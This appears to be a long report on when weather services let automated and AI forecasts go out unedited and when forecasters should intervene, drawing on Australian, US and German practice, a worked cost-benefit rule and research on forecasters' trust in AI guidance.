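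Software can test the input for unfamiliar conditions. The simplest method flags any value outside the range in the training data, but this misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. In *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025) use past data to estimate the joint probability of the input and the model's prediction, and treat a low probability as a warning. On a range of scientific data, including satellite images, this estimate was strongly related to the size of the error. *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026) builds a check for unfamiliar input into a small model that forecasts temperature six hours ahead, and reports that it detected artificial hot spots almost perfectly. Such hot spots are much easier to detect than the slightly altered analysis that disrupted ECMWF's model. Even a reliable check would flag some forecasts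 that turn out to be accurate, and would miss record-breaking weather that develops from familiar input.

Terrain causes more predictable errors in physics-based models. A service can record each station's errors and sort them by wind direction, season and time of day, which would reveal the error with warm air east of the Appalachians. Once the service knows about such an error, software can usually correct it, and the case becomes routine again. The record doesn't help with new stations or with winds that are rare at a station.

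The service can check for missing observations by comparing the number of readings that reached the analysis with the usual number. This check can find a failed satellite feed, but not a working instrument that can't detect the conditions that matter. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Convective Initiation Nowcasting Uncertainty Estimation* (2025) tested several networks that predict new thunderstorms up to an hour ahead from satellite images. Where the spreading top of an older storm hid the area below, the networks correctly predicted two new storms but did poorly in the surrounding areas where none formed.

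### Handing over the least certain cases

*Selective prediction* uses one or more of these signs to decide whether to release a forecast. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) gives the standard form, in which software produces a forecast f(x) and an uncertainty score g(x), and releases the forecast only if the score is no higher than a threshold τ. *Coverage* is the share of forecasts released, and *risk* is the average error among those. A weather service has to publish a forecast for every day, so it would pass any case with a score above the threshold to a person.

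Suppose a service issues 1,000 forecasts, 50 of them with serious errors, and flags the 200 with the widest spread. The flagged forecasts include 30 of the 50 with serious errors.

| Group | Forecasts | Serious errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for a forecaster | 200 | 30 | 15% |
| Delegated to automation | 800 | 20 | 2.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 50 | 5% |

The flag works, since serious errors are six times as common among the flagged forecasts as among the rest. But 20 serious errors still go out unreviewed. If forecasters correct half of the 30 they see, the total falls from 50 to 35. If 200 forecasts had been flagged at random, forecasters would have seen about 10 serious errors, and correcting half of those would have left about 45.

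Forecasters might also spoil some of the 170 flagged forecasts that were good enough. If they turned 15 of these, about 9 percent, into serious errors, the whole gain would disappear. Besides the quality of the flag, the calculation must therefore include how often forecasters repair a bad forecast and how often they damage a good one, both measured through verification.

Repeating the count for every threshold gives the *risk–coverage curve*. In the example, the error rate is 5 percent at full coverage and 2.5 percent when the service delegates 80 percent of its forecasts. A useless flag would leave the error rate at 5 percent at every level of coverage, while a perfect flag would pick out the 50 bad forecasts and bring it to zero with 95 percent delegated. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) describes the distance between the actual curve and this ideal as a standard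 measure of how good the flag is. The curve covers only the delegated forecasts, so a service can achieve a low error rate on it by sending its forecasters more cases than they have time to read.

Researchers have drawn similar curves for several kinds of weather by discarding the most uncertain cases and scoring the rest. In *Evidential Deep Learning* (2023), scores for rain and snow forecasts improved consistently as the researchers discarded more cases. Scores for the thunderstorm networks also improved, but that test covered only the Great Plains in June 2021. None of these tests shows that a forecaster would have done better on the discarded cases, which may have been hard for forecasters too.

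*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found that discarding the most uncertain fifth of cases raised one model's F1 score, which accounts for both missed fires and false alarms, by 7.5 percent. For some of the models tested, the dangerous cases were also the more uncertain ones, so handing over the uncertain cases would send forecasters a large share of the fires. For others, uncertainty was spread more evenly between dangerous and harmless cases, so a service can't assume that the cases flagged as difficult will also be the dangerous ones.

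These are all research experiments, and there is no documented case of a weather service using selective prediction operationally to decide which forecasts its staff handle. Japan's reliability classes are the closest in form, but no one is required to act on a C rating.

### Directing forecasters to hazards

The invented example counted every serious error equally. Suppose a flagged forecast of light rain has a 15 percent chance of being seriously wrong, and a delegated forecast of extreme heat has a 2.5 percent chance. If a serious error in the rain forecast would do one unit of harm and one in the heat forecast would do ten, the expected harm is 0.15 units for the rain and 0.25 for the heat. The heat forecast therefore deserves attention first, if a forecaster is equally likely to improve either.

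Ramsdale (2024) argues in a Met Office proposal, *Towards a Future Forecast Process*, that forecasters have far more data than they can examine, and that under pressure they fall back on familiar sources, which may not be the most valuable. He suggests starting with a particular hazard and using machine learning to recommend the times, places and tools that deserve a forecaster's attention. People would still make the final decision. The research was under way in 2024 and used coarse weather data and an archive of past severe weather warnings.

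Software trained in this way would probably have flagged the Dallas heat, which ensemble spread would have missed, and would not have flagged a front with uncertain timing that brought only drizzle. But it would learn mainly which situations led forecasters to issue warnings. A storm that everyone overlooked does not appear in an archive of warnings, so the software may miss the next one too unless the developers add records of weather damage.

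## Writing the rule for when a forecaster intervenes

Whether software or a person picks out a forecast for attention, the service still has to decide whether a forecaster should work on it. The answer depends on whether the errors a forecaster is likely to correct outweigh the good forecasts they might spoil and the time the work takes. For one forecast, the expected benefit is:

benefit = p × r × H − (1 − p) × s × D − c

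p is the chance that the automated forecast is seriously wrong, r is the chance that the forecaster corrects a wrong forecast, and H is the harm this avoids. s is the chance that the forecaster spoils a good forecast, D is the harm this causes, and c is the cost of the forecaster's time.

Suppose an automated forecast has a 5 percent chance of being seriously wrong. A forecaster would correct 40 percent of such errors and avoid 100 units of harm each time, but would spoil 2 percent of the good forecasts and cause 20 units of harm each time. The work costs one unit. The expected benefit is then:

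0.05 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.95 × 0.02 × 20 − 1 = 2 − 0.38 − 1 = +0.62

The forecast is worth a forecaster's time. If both harms were a tenth as large, perhaps because few people live there, the result would be 0.2 − 0.038 − 1, or about −0.84, and the case would be routine even with the same weather and the same forecaster skill.

High stakes alone don't justify the work. With the original harms, the result would fall to −0.88 if the forecaster could correct only one error in ten. The value of a forecaster's time also varies from shift to shift. If a storm elsewhere doubles that value, the result is −0.38, so a forecast worth attention on a quiet morning may not be worth it on a busy afternoon.

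Setting the benefit to zero gives the chance of error above which the work pays:

p = (c + s × D) / (r × H + s × D)

This is about 3.5 percent in the high-stakes case and about 26 percent in the low-stakes case. Applying a single uncertainty cut-off to every forecast would therefore send forecasters too many harmless cases or too few dangerous ones.

A service that keeps both versions of its forecasts can estimate p, r and s from verification. The harms are much harder to estimate, because an error that makes a farmer lose a crop may not affect a commuter at all. A forecaster on shift also has no time to work out five numbers for every grid.

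### The Australian rule of 2019

The Australian Bureau of Meteorology's rule uses broad categories instead. From 2008, its forecasters built each seven-day forecast in a graphical editor by choosing the model or other guidance they thought best and editing its grids of temperature, wind and rain. Sturrock and Griffiths (2020), in *The changing role of operational meteorologists*, explain that the Bureau came to doubt whether these edits improved accuracy enough to justify the time they took. In 2019 it introduced the *Optimised Forecast Process*, which lets forecasters edit the grids only when the case meets certain criteria.

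The forecaster first loads FirstCutForecast, software that uses the consensus blend, raises wind speeds around mountains, keeps the weather elements consistent with one another and fills in descriptions such as "Patchy Frost". The forecaster compares the result with the weather they expect and makes two assessments. *Probability* is their confidence in the expected weather, with ratings such as Unlikely and Likely. *Value* is how much a change to the forecast would contribute to the community's safety and prosperity, with ratings such as Moderate and Extremely High.

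A matrix combines the two ratings. The result is "no intervention" if a change would have no effect on the service people receive, "intervention recommended" if it would have a demonstrable effect, and "intervention required" if the effect would be critical. Sturrock and Griffiths give enough detail to place three cases:

| Case | Probability | Value of a change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible tropical cyclone, six days ahead | Unlikely | Extremely High | Recommended |
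| Thunderstorms over land with bushfires, three to four days ahead | Likely | High to Very High | Recommended or required |
| The same thunderstorms over unaffected land | Likely | Low to Moderate | No intervention |

The rule applied to forecasts for three or more days ahead. Forecasters still used their own judgement for today, tomorrow and the day after.

The probability in the matrix measures the forecaster's confidence in the weather, which is different from the p in the calculation. A forecaster who is less sure what will happen therefore needs a stronger reason to intervene. This makes sense even for a service that wants people to handle the hard cases. A forecaster who considers every scenario for day six unlikely has nothing better to put in place of the automated forecast, and so has a small r in the calculation.

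The chance that FirstCutForecast is wrong affects the result only through the forecaster's opinion of how much a change would matter. Two forecasters who agree about the weather could therefore reach different results because one trusts the guidance more. The Bureau's operating procedures leave less room for such differences. According to Just and Foley, they let forecasters intervene only for known deficiencies of FirstCutForecast in weather with a significant impact on the community, and require them to record their reasons.

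The matrix also has no separate entry for the forecaster's time. Using it saves editing time, but the forecaster still has to study the weather before rating it. Sturrock and Griffiths regard this study as essential because forecasters can't advise anyone about a forecast they don't understand.

### The bushfires of October 2019

On 8 October 2019, fires were flaring up in northeast New South Wales and southeast Queensland after three very dry, warm years. The forecasters on shift were busy with fire forecasts and warnings for that day and the next, but also had to assess the forecast for 10 to 15 October. The models suggested 10 to 20 mm of rain over the burning areas on 11 and 12 October, enough to damp down the fires if it were widespread.

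The forecasters expected the rain to come from thunderstorms, which might leave some places with less than 1 mm and others with well over 20 mm. Severe gusts could make the fires spread erratically, and lightning could start new ones. Emergency services that saw only the rainfall figures might have counted on rain that never arrived and failed to prepare for the wind.

The forecasters mostly accepted the automated chance of rain. In Queensland they adjusted it in places but focused on marking where thunderstorms were likely, while in New South Wales they focused on how the forecast described the storms. They would have left the thunderstorm forecast alone over land without fires or drought. As in the invented calculation, whether the same forecast problem was routine depended on the stakes.

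Thunderstorms were widespread on both days, with many rainfall totals around 10 mm and a few up to 50 mm. Sturrock and Griffiths, who both worked at the Bureau, chose this case to illustrate the process and did not score the edited forecast against the unedited one. The usual scores would probably have shown little difference, because the forecasters hardly changed the rainfall. Their edits mainly made the published forecast agree with what the Bureau was telling fire agencies, radio audiences and people on social media. A rule that allowed edits only to improve accuracy might have prevented these edits.

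### How the boundary moved

The Australian boundary was first set further ahead, at day five, and only in New South Wales. Managers in the state's office worried about the extra work of producing detailed grids for seven days. They promoted a standard process for the later days so that forecasters could concentrate on the first few days and on high-impact weather. Before adopting it, staff compared forecasters' grids for days five to seven with those the standard process would have produced, and found no obvious loss of quality. In 2012, local meteorologists turned the process into the FirstCutForecast software. Forecasters began using it for days five to seven and changed the result only when they had a strong justification based on community impact.

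Other state offices had access to the software but used it little. Their managers gave it less support, and early versions left out thunderstorms, drizzle, fog and frost, and described all precipitation as "showers" or "snow showers". A forecaster who expected fog therefore had to intervene regardless of the rule. The Bureau later added more weather types, and its verification work supported wider use. In mid-2018 and mid-2019 it introduced national procedures that made FirstCutForecast the standard for days three to seven. By the end of 2019, the seven offices were running the software about as often as New South Wales, though the number of runs doesn't show how many forecast days each one covered.

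The software had to improve before the boundary could move, and it has improved further since. Owen, Abellan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a sustainable workflow for post-processing development and evaluation*, report that in August 2024 the Bureau moved its rain forecasts to a new system, which corrects model rainfall with a machine learning method called RainForests. Forecasters no longer need to make routine corrections to the rain guidance, which saves them a great deal of time. But users have reported shortcomings in rare cases of extreme rain, so those cases may still need a forecaster. The developers are trying to fix these shortcomings.

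The Bureau of Meteorology's current public commitments are less specific than the 2019 matrix. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transparency Statement* (2026), last updated in March, says the Bureau uses machine learning to calibrate, verify and automate forecasts, with scientists and meteorologists providing quality control "as appropriate". The Bureau is researching neural networks but does not use them for its forecasts.

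WAFIC's *BOM to change weather forecasts*, a notice from a Western Australian fishing industry body, also describes a Bureau proposal to issue routine public forecasts four times a day instead of two, probably from September 2025. If each forecast starts from new guidance, a forecaster who has changed Saturday's thunderstorms must carry the change forward or reconsider it every time. An intervention that takes ten minutes per forecast could take forty minutes over a day, so the rule should count the daily total.

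### The American boundary

The US National Weather Service's Central Region, which has 38 forecast offices, had a similar problem. Each office had its own tools and preferred models, so forecasts could change abruptly at the boundary between two offices' areas. In 2008 the region set up a team from management and the forecasters' union. The team found that many offices weren't following the existing policy for days four to seven. It recommended dropping that policy, investigating a blend of models for those days and putting more emphasis on the near term.

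The team's projects led to a standard process for days four to seven and to ForecastBuilder, a program that produces a consistent set of grids. The Central Region focused on giving its offices a common starting point, while the Australian Bureau also set a test for each edit. A common starting point makes neighbouring forecasts more alike, but it doesn't stop forecasters from spending an hour on changes that nobody will notice.

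In April 2025, the forecasters' union announced an agreement covering every office in the contiguous United States (NWSEO, 2025). Offices start from ForecastBuilder and the National Blend of Models for the whole week but may still edit the grids to keep the local forecast accurate. A second agreement, announced at the same time for short-staffed offices, allows neighbouring offices to pool staff and offer a reduced service. When an office has too few forecasters, they have less time to spare for editing, so more forecasts become routine even if the guidance is no better.

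A year later, Manikin and Rudack (2026) reported in *An Overview of the National Blend of Models (NBM)* that the blend had become the official gridded forecast for days four to seven in the contiguous United States. The national Weather Prediction Center makes only minor edits, in consultation with local offices. Local offices still edit the blend for the first three days, but the Weather Service intends to pursue a national process for those days too.

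Staffing limits how much the Weather Prediction Center can edit. According to its *About the Medium Range Forecast* (2026), one meteorologist covers the contiguous United States on the overnight shift and another on the day shift. Each has five and a half hours before that shift's grids are due, and also draws maps of pressure and fronts, prepares 16 six-hour rainfall forecasts and writes a discussion of the weather. One person can't review every town in the country for four days ahead, so most of the blend goes out unedited.

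Local offices are also editing short-term forecasts less. *Changes to NWS Operations for 2026* (Main, 2026) describes the new procedure at the office in Albany, New York. Forecasters there used to update the forecast for about the next 12 hours every four hours, but now update it only if it is "significantly off-track". This applies editing by exception to the same day's weather, which the Australian rule of 2019 left to forecasters' judgement. Main's slides give no figure for "significantly", so the forecaster on shift has to judge whether the error is large enough to justify an update.

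AccuWeather, a private American company, describes its approach in more general terms. Porter and Moss (2017), in *From Short Fuse Warnings to Long Range Forecasts*, write that its forecasters regularly target high-impact events, where they can add most to the models. This is the company's own claim, and it combines two things that the calculation separates. The harm may be greatest in high-impact weather, but the forecaster's chance of correcting an error may not be. Porter and Moss offer no test for distinguishing the two, whereas forecasters using the Australian matrix at least rate confidence and value separately.

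### Four places to draw the line

A boundary based on lead time is easy for staff to follow and for managers to check. It also fits the evidence that forecasters tend to add the most value to forecasts for the first day or two. But some forecasts beyond the boundary have faults that a person could predict.

The National Blend has such a fault. For elements such as temperature, it corrects each model using that model's errors over roughly the past 60 to 120 days. If a model has run two degrees too cool since late winter, the blend adds two degrees to its next forecast. That correction may be wrong for the first heatwave of the season and turn a correct model forecast of 36 °C into 38 °C. Manikin and Rudack list this among the blend's known problems. A forecaster knows when the first heatwave is coming and can check the forecast in minutes, so the first heatwave would be a sensible exception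 to a rule based on lead time, though fixing the software would be better.

A service can instead draw the boundary by weather element, as the Australian Bureau has in effect done by ending routine corrections to rain. Ending them suits elements with good observations, because software can use the observations to correct its own errors. The National Blend corrects temperature this way, but it has no reliable analysis of visibility to use for this. Experts instead choose fixed weights for the visibility models, and Manikin and Rudack call these choices very subjective. The case for leaving visibility to the blend is therefore weaker.

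Elements also depend on one another. According to the National Weather Service's *National Digital Forecast Database and Local Database Description and Specifications* (2023), a central computer derives relative humidity and the heat index with no input from local offices. A local forecaster who raises the temperature still changes both. Australian forecasters had to run extra tools after an edit, for example to make sure that the dew point (the temperature at which the air becomes saturated) did not exceed the temperature. A one-minute edit can therefore require several more minutes of repairs, and skipping them can leave a contradiction in the forecast.

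A boundary based on the product takes account of who will use the forecast. The Albany office no longer updates its general forecast every four hours, but its staff still check the forecast before sending a *spot forecast*, which covers a single site such as a wildfire. The temperature grid may be identical in both products, but a fire crew has asked for the spot forecast and will act on it.

Judging each case separately can take all of this into account, but it takes the most time and depends most on the forecaster. The Australian process keeps the work manageable by applying several boundaries in turn. Lead time determines which forecasts the rule covers, known deficiencies narrow where forecasters look, and forecasters use the matrix to decide the remaining cases.

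### Severe weather warnings

The harms in the calculation are far larger for a warning, so a smaller chance of error justifies a forecaster's time. If both harms in the invented case are a thousand times as large, the forecaster's time hardly matters, but the chance of error must still exceed about 1 percent to justify intervening. Below that level, forecasters do more harm by spoiling good warnings than they prevent by correcting bad ones. High stakes are therefore a reason to put skilled people on warnings and to check their results.

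The US National Weather Service tells its offices to put warnings first and not to let work on the forecast grids interfere with them. It also tells them to update the grids whenever they no longer represent the weather, especially during high-impact weather. Both instructions make sense, but they are hard for the same forecaster to follow at once when a line of storms arrives. Automating the rest of the grid makes this easier.

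A warning and the everyday forecast can also require different values. In Australia, a single value in the forecast database could determine both the public forecast and the area covered by a warning. Foley, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Using Evidence to Streamline Forecast Production*, call these conflicts "service tensions". Forecasters had been resolving them by hand, for instance by adjusting a grid so that the warning covered the right area. A service that stops these adjustments because they make the everyday forecast less accurate may also put the warning in the wrong place. Foley and colleagues therefore argue that, to rely more on automated forecasts, the Bureau of Meteorology needs to redefine the services or add separate values for different purposes.

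Somebody also has to explain a warning to the people who must act on it. In WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), Hogsett of the National Hurricane Center argues that lives and property would be in greater danger without experts to evaluate the tools and communicate a coherent message about risk. The Center tested its AI tools with partners before using them for operational decisions, and then treated their output as guidance. Hogsett's argument is an experienced official's judgement, not a measurement, but it is about advice as much as accuracy. Even if an AI model produced a better track than the forecasters on every storm, someone would still have to tell an emergency manager how much confidence to place in it.

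### Airport forecasts

Airlines use the *terminal aerodrome forecast*, a short coded forecast for one airport in a format set by the World Meteorological Organization. Forecasters issue it at fixed times and on special request. *AutoTAF* (Godau, Shepherdley and colleagues, 2001) describes a joint project of the Australian Bureau and RMIT University in Melbourne to automate some of this repetitive work. The software takes model output, applies rules that forecasters can modify, and suggests a finished forecast.

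Under the Optimised Forecast Process, the automated forecast stands unless a forecaster has reason to change it. AutoTAF instead gives the forecaster a draft to consider, which saves less time but suits a product in which a small error can matter a great deal. Changing the timing of fog by an hour has little effect on a town forecast, but it may determine whether an aircraft can land or has to divert. The weak guidance on visibility is another reason for caution. But if forecasters nearly always accept the draft, a service may be paying for a review that forecasters don't really carry out. Godau and colleagues describe a design from 2001 and give no results, so their paper is not evidence for leaving airport forecasts to today's automation.

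### Routine text

Forecast text can be wrong even when the numbers behind it are right. Before 2019, Australian forecasters sometimes edited a grid carefully, but the software still wrote sentences that missed the main point. At other times they distorted the grid to get the sentence they wanted, which made the published map worse. Letting forecasters edit the text separately avoids both problems, and the Australian and American systems allow it.

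Government Transformation's *Case study* describes how the Met Office tried using AI to write the Shipping Forecast, its bulletin for sailors. The team tested two methods. One turned hourly model data into a video, which a model trained on images and language then described. The other used fixed rules to convert the data into basic statements, which a language model rewrote as a readable report. After four weeks of development, the system could write a forecast in under five minutes, while an expert takes between a few hours and a day, according to the article. The system's accuracy was between 52 and 62 percent.

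The article doesn't define accuracy. If the figures mean that 38 to 48 percent of the statements were wrong, the error rate was well above even the 26 percent threshold in the low-stakes example. A meteorologist would have to check the whole text against the data, which would use up some of the time saved. Errors also differ in importance, since an awkward phrase is harmless to a sailor but a gale left out of the forecast could be fatal. These were prototypes, and the Met Office planned to have expert meteorologists evaluate AI-written regional scripts in a live pilot. The pilot could support a rule only if the evaluators counted dangerous errors separately from clumsy wording and recorded how long the checking took.

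The Australian Bureau already requires people to review, validate and authorise any public content that AI creates or helps to create. This is stricter than its standard for forecast output, which is quality control "as appropriate". But the boundary between the two standards is unclear, because software can turn rainfall figures corrected by machine learning directly into public text.

### Who is responsible for an unedited forecast

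It is clear who made the decision when a forecaster changes a temperature, but if the automated value goes out unchanged, responsibility could lie with the forecaster on shift, the manager who approved the rule or the people who built the software.

The Australian Bureau has made its Chief Information and Technology Officer accountable for its use of AI, and its executive team oversees that use. The public can therefore hold that officer responsible for the technology in general, but the officer can't judge whether a particular frost forecast needs changing. When the Bureau planned to produce forecasts nationally, a critic asked whether someone in Melbourne watching half the country would notice a local frost in southern Western Australia. In Education Career's *BOM responds to forecast concerns*, the Bureau's head, Dr Johnson, replied that local experts would see every local forecast before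 publication. That promise puts responsibility close to the people affected, but it also commits the Bureau to paying someone to look at every forecast, including routine ones.

Under the American instruction of 2023, everyone who contributes to the national forecast database shares "ownership" of it. Local offices are responsible for keeping their grids consistent with their neighbours'. If an office's grid is missing, the system fills the gap from the National Blend where it can. If a grid is out of date, the office receives an alert, but the old grid still goes into the national map. The public can therefore receive a forecast that no one chose to issue that day. Shared ownership also leaves it unclear who should answer for a bad day-five forecast if the blend supplied the numbers and neither the Weather Prediction Center nor the local office changed them.

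The Australian matrix is clearer on this point, because the forecaster on shift chooses "no intervention" after assessing the forecast. But although forecasters record their reasons when they intervene in the standard process, they may leave no explanation when they mistakenly decide not to. A service could ask forecasters for one line of explanation whenever they leave the automated forecast unchanged in high-impact weather. This would take little time and would later show whether they had considered the danger or overlooked it.

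## What forecasters and the public need before they rely on automation

A forecaster who leaves an automated forecast unchanged may believe it is right, or may only be following a rule against editing routine forecasts. *Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a system, and *trustworthiness* is whether that reliance is justified. A forecast's trustworthiness depends on how often it is seriously wrong in the situations where people use it. Even a well-designed rule will work badly if forecasters trust the automation so little that they keep editing routine forecasts, or so much that they miss the exceptions.

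### When trust and trustworthiness differ

A forecaster's trust in an automated forecast doesn't have to match its error rate exactly, as long as it leads her to the right decision about whether to intervene. In the invented high-stakes case used to explain the intervention rule, her work is worthwhile if the forecast has more than about a 3.5 percent chance of being seriously wrong. If the real chance is 2 percent but she believes it is 8, she works on the forecast and the service loses about 0.6 units, because the effort outweighs the expected benefit. If the real chance is 8 percent but she believes it is 2, she leaves the forecast alone and the service misses a benefit of about 1.8 units. If the real chance is 8 percent but she believes it is 20, her overestimate does no harm, because she should intervene either way.

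Forecasters can trust automation too little, as Australian forecasters did in 2016 when they made good temperature forecasts in the Northern Territory worse. They can also trust it too much, for example by taking a simulated storm as fact because it looks like a radar image.

Trust should be distinguished from trustworthiness because a service can raise trust by presenting a forecast better without making it more accurate. *Exploring Trustworthy AI in Weather and Climate*, a NISS webinar summary, reports a different view from Amy McGovern, who studies AI for weather at the University of Oklahoma. She holds that trustworthiness is subjective, comes from a person's experience and varies between people. It does vary with what people need, since a visibility forecast that is good enough for a walker may not be good enough for a pilot. But for a given use, the number of serious errors doesn't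 depend on how anyone feels about the forecast.

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues (2025), in *(Re) Conceptualizing trustworthy AI*, argue that developers can't fully guarantee trust or trustworthiness, or build them entirely into a system. This applies to weather forecasting, where a model update or an unusual season can change how much people should rely on the same software.

### Interviews with American forecasters

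Cains, Wirz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness*, studied how forecasters judge AI guidance they have never used. Between October 2021 and May 2022, they interviewed 16 forecasters from different US National Weather Service offices for about an hour and a half each. Nine reviewed a prototype neural network that estimates whether a storm will be a supercell (a long-lived rotating storm), part of a line of storms or disorganised. The other seven reviewed a prototype model that gives the probability of hail at least 2.54 cm across.

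After a short introduction, the forecasters rated the product's trustworthiness on a scale of 0 to 10. The ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three of the seven who saw the hail product declined to rate it because they knew too little about it. The forecasters then read six notes about the product while thinking aloud, and said whether each note made the product seem more trustworthy.

| Subject of the note | Forecasters who read it | More trustworthy | No effect | Less trustworthy |
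|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification results | 16 | 14 | 2 | 0 |
| AI technique | 16 | 13 | 3 | 0 |
| Training | 16 | 11 | 2 | 1 |
| Who developed it | 16 | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| Interactive display (storm type only) | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Use with a second weather model (storm type only) | 9 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Input variables (hail only) | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Comparison with an existing hail outlook (hail only) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |

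The published counts for training add up to only 14. Of the notes that everyone read, the verification results helped most. The two forecasters they did not sway said they lacked the information to interpret the statistics. Forecasters were most divided over the note explaining that the developers had trained the storm-type network on one weather model and then applied it to another. Some took this as a reason for caution, while others were reassured because they knew the second model well and the predicted storms were where they expected.

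Cains and colleagues warn against treating these results as a checklist. Another reason not to is that everyone who reviewed a product saw the same verification results for it, so the study can't show whether forecasters would have trusted a worse product less. None of the notes was specifically about when the product fails, although at least half the forecasters had said in a survey beforehand that this was essential to know, both in training and on shift.

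Forecasters who gave medium or high first ratings often explained that the output matched their understanding of how storms behave. Comparing the two is a sensible first check because it can expose a product that puts storms where none could form. But a forecaster who trusts guidance mainly because it agrees with her will tend to dismiss it when she is wrong, which is when it could help her most.

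Many forecasters also wanted to try guidance repeatedly before relying on it. One said of a new model, "I do not believe it until I understand it and see it in action". Another said experienced forecasters build a mental library of which models do best in which situations. Forecasters have little time to study how a model works during a severe storm, so one asked for training on this before the season.

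*National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (Wirz, Demuth and colleagues, 2024) reports on 29 interviews about AI in general. Sixteen of these are interviews that Cains and colleagues also used, so the two papers don't independently support each other. The other 13, held between December 2022 and July 2023, were with forecasters who deal with coastal fog.

To test whether the label "AI" affects trust, the researchers withheld it from 12 of the 29 forecasters until the end of the interview, although some guessed from the technical description. None of the 12 said that learning the product was AI lowered their opinion of it, and some became more enthusiastic. One said they would probably assume that a machine learning product was better than one without it, but admitted that this was probably the wrong way to think. Developers usually train a model once and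 retrain it only occasionally, but several forecasters believed that AI products keep learning from every forecast they make. A forecaster who believes this may wait for a fault to disappear by itself.

No one in the 29 interviews opposed using AI, but Wirz and colleagues note that opponents may have declined to take part or kept quiet in front of the researchers. Several forecasters worried that AI models would miss extreme events because the training data contained so few, and many feared that AI would replace forecasters or had heard others express that fear. Reservations were more common in the later interviews, when forecasters had more experience of AI products. But those interviews were with different people who forecast a different hazard, so they don't show that experience made anyone more cautious.

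Both papers measure what forecasters say, and a forecaster who rates a product 8 out of 10 may still ignore it on a busy night. Testbeds, where forecasters try experimental products, can come closer to measuring behaviour. One interviewee who took part in a spring experiment at the Hazardous Weather Testbed in the United States was impressed by AI after seeing it improve on the version then in use. Another had begun using machine learning forecasts from Colorado State University to decide which area to concentrate on in a severe weather forecasting contest. These are personal accounts, not test results. A testbed could get much better evidence by having forecasters work on the same storms with and without the new product and scoring both sets of forecasts. This would show whether they used the product and whether it helped.

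### How automated forecasts gained ground in Australia

Australian Bureau of Meteorology offices outside New South Wales made little use of FirstCutForecast at first, partly because of weak management support and missing weather types. According to Just and Foley, forecasters also distrusted the guidance behind it. They assumed it was poor, disliked the way it smeared out weather features when models disagreed, and feared that the forecast would flip-flop if each new issue started from fresh guidance.

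The Bureau's verification results mostly contradicted the first and last of these beliefs. Meanwhile, the developers improved the guidance and the software, partly in response to forecasters' comments, and national managers backed the change. Average use across the offices rose to about the New South Wales level.

The evidence for this rise comes from computer logs, so it doesn't depend on what forecasters tell an interviewer. But by then the software was part of the Bureau's standard procedure, so forecasters ran it partly because they were told to. They could also run it and then redraw the result. The share of automated values that reached the public unchanged would be a better measure of reliance. Even that would not show what persuaded forecasters, because verification, guidance, management support and the procedures all changed in the same few years.

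Loveday and colleagues say verification has given forecasters and managers more confidence in the automated forecasts. They helped build the verification system, so they are not neutral judges of its influence. But forecasters from several teams used its data to build their own prototype dashboards, which suggests they saw some value in it. One of those prototypes became the basis for the dashboards the Bureau now uses every day.

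The Central Region of the US National Weather Service involved its forecasters earlier than Australia did. Its team of managers and union members replied to every comment, tried each change in a group of offices, and adjusted it before introducing it across the region. After the new process for days four to seven worked, offices were more willing to accept the team's later proposals. In Australia, managers pushed for the changes and forecasters contributed less, and Just and Foley found the forecasters less engaged. However, Australia achieved a common national process sooner.

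A service can get forecasters to use automation before they trust it. Use without trust may be enough for an ordinary temperature grid. It is riskier when the service also depends on forecasters to notice and record where the automation fails, because people who had little say in a process have less reason to help improve it.

### The German trial of AICON

Before AICON went into full operation, forecasters at the German weather service spent six months comparing it almost daily with ICON and with other models, both physics-based and AI. According to Göcke and colleagues, the aim was to let forecasters learn how AICON behaves and build trust in a new kind of model, while the developers collected their comments.

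The forecasters concentrated on rain, temperature, wind and surface pressure in Germany and central Europe, up to three days ahead. They found AICON about as good as ICON and useful in daily work. It often placed local rainfall peaks correctly, including those caused by hills, but sometimes exaggerated the effect of the terrain. It seemed to handle rain along fronts better than rain from showers and thunderstorms. The forecasters also noticed that it underestimated strong winds and, like other models, missed the highest rainfall in a few extreme cases.

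The forecasters used no quantitative measures, so we can't tell how many of them shared each impression or how many cases it was based on. Some of the impressions agree with separate verification against observations, which found AICON's and ICON's rain forecasts about equally good overall. Their impression that AICON's fields were smoother than ICON's also agrees with a mathematical analysis of the maps. This agreement suggests that careful daily users can recognise a model's general characteristics without scores.

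But the trial was unlikely to reveal some faults. AICON produces unrealistic spots of heavy coastal rain in forecasts more than about 72 hours ahead, which the forecasters seldom looked at. The six months before full operation also ran from September to early March, so they missed the summer, when thunderstorms matter most in Germany. The developers did score AICON on the summer of 2025 by running it on past data, but this did not test whether forecasters could judge in real time when to trust it.

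The trial doesn't show how much the forecasters came to rely on AICON either. Göcke and colleagues report that the forecasters found it useful, but not how often they followed it when it disagreed with ICON. Reliance is easier to see among American hurricane forecasters, because anyone can compare the official track of Hurricane Isaias in 2026 with the AI forecast they followed closely.

### What forecasters object to

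Some forecasters object to automation for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Just and Foley report that giving up the grids can feel like giving up the work that drew people to meteorology, and that some forecasters feel "automated out of a job". They reply that forecasters are needed more than ever because so many users want help with decisions. This may reassure forecasters who fear redundancy, but it doesn't help those who love working out the weather and would rather not spend the day advising emergency managers by telephone. Better verification won't help them either, because they may already accept that the automated forecast is accurate.

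In interviews by Wirz and colleagues, some forecasters welcomed this change. One expected to become a kind of translator of science, with more time for users such as the Coast Guard. Others feared for their jobs but said that the duty to protect life and property came first. They may well believe this, but public servants would also be expected to say it to a researcher.

A second objection is that blends blur the weather. Some forecasters would rather publish one detailed scenario that makes physical sense. Suppose a northerly wind of 30 km/h will swing round to a southerly of 30 km/h as a front passes, and three models put the change at 2, 4 and 6 pm. At 3 pm two models have a northerly and one a southerly, so the average is:

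(30 + 30 − 30) / 3 = 10 km/h from the north

At 5 pm the average is 10 km/h from the south. The blend therefore shows light winds from 2 to 6 pm, which none of the models predicts. This could badly mislead a fire crew, whose main danger is the sudden change.

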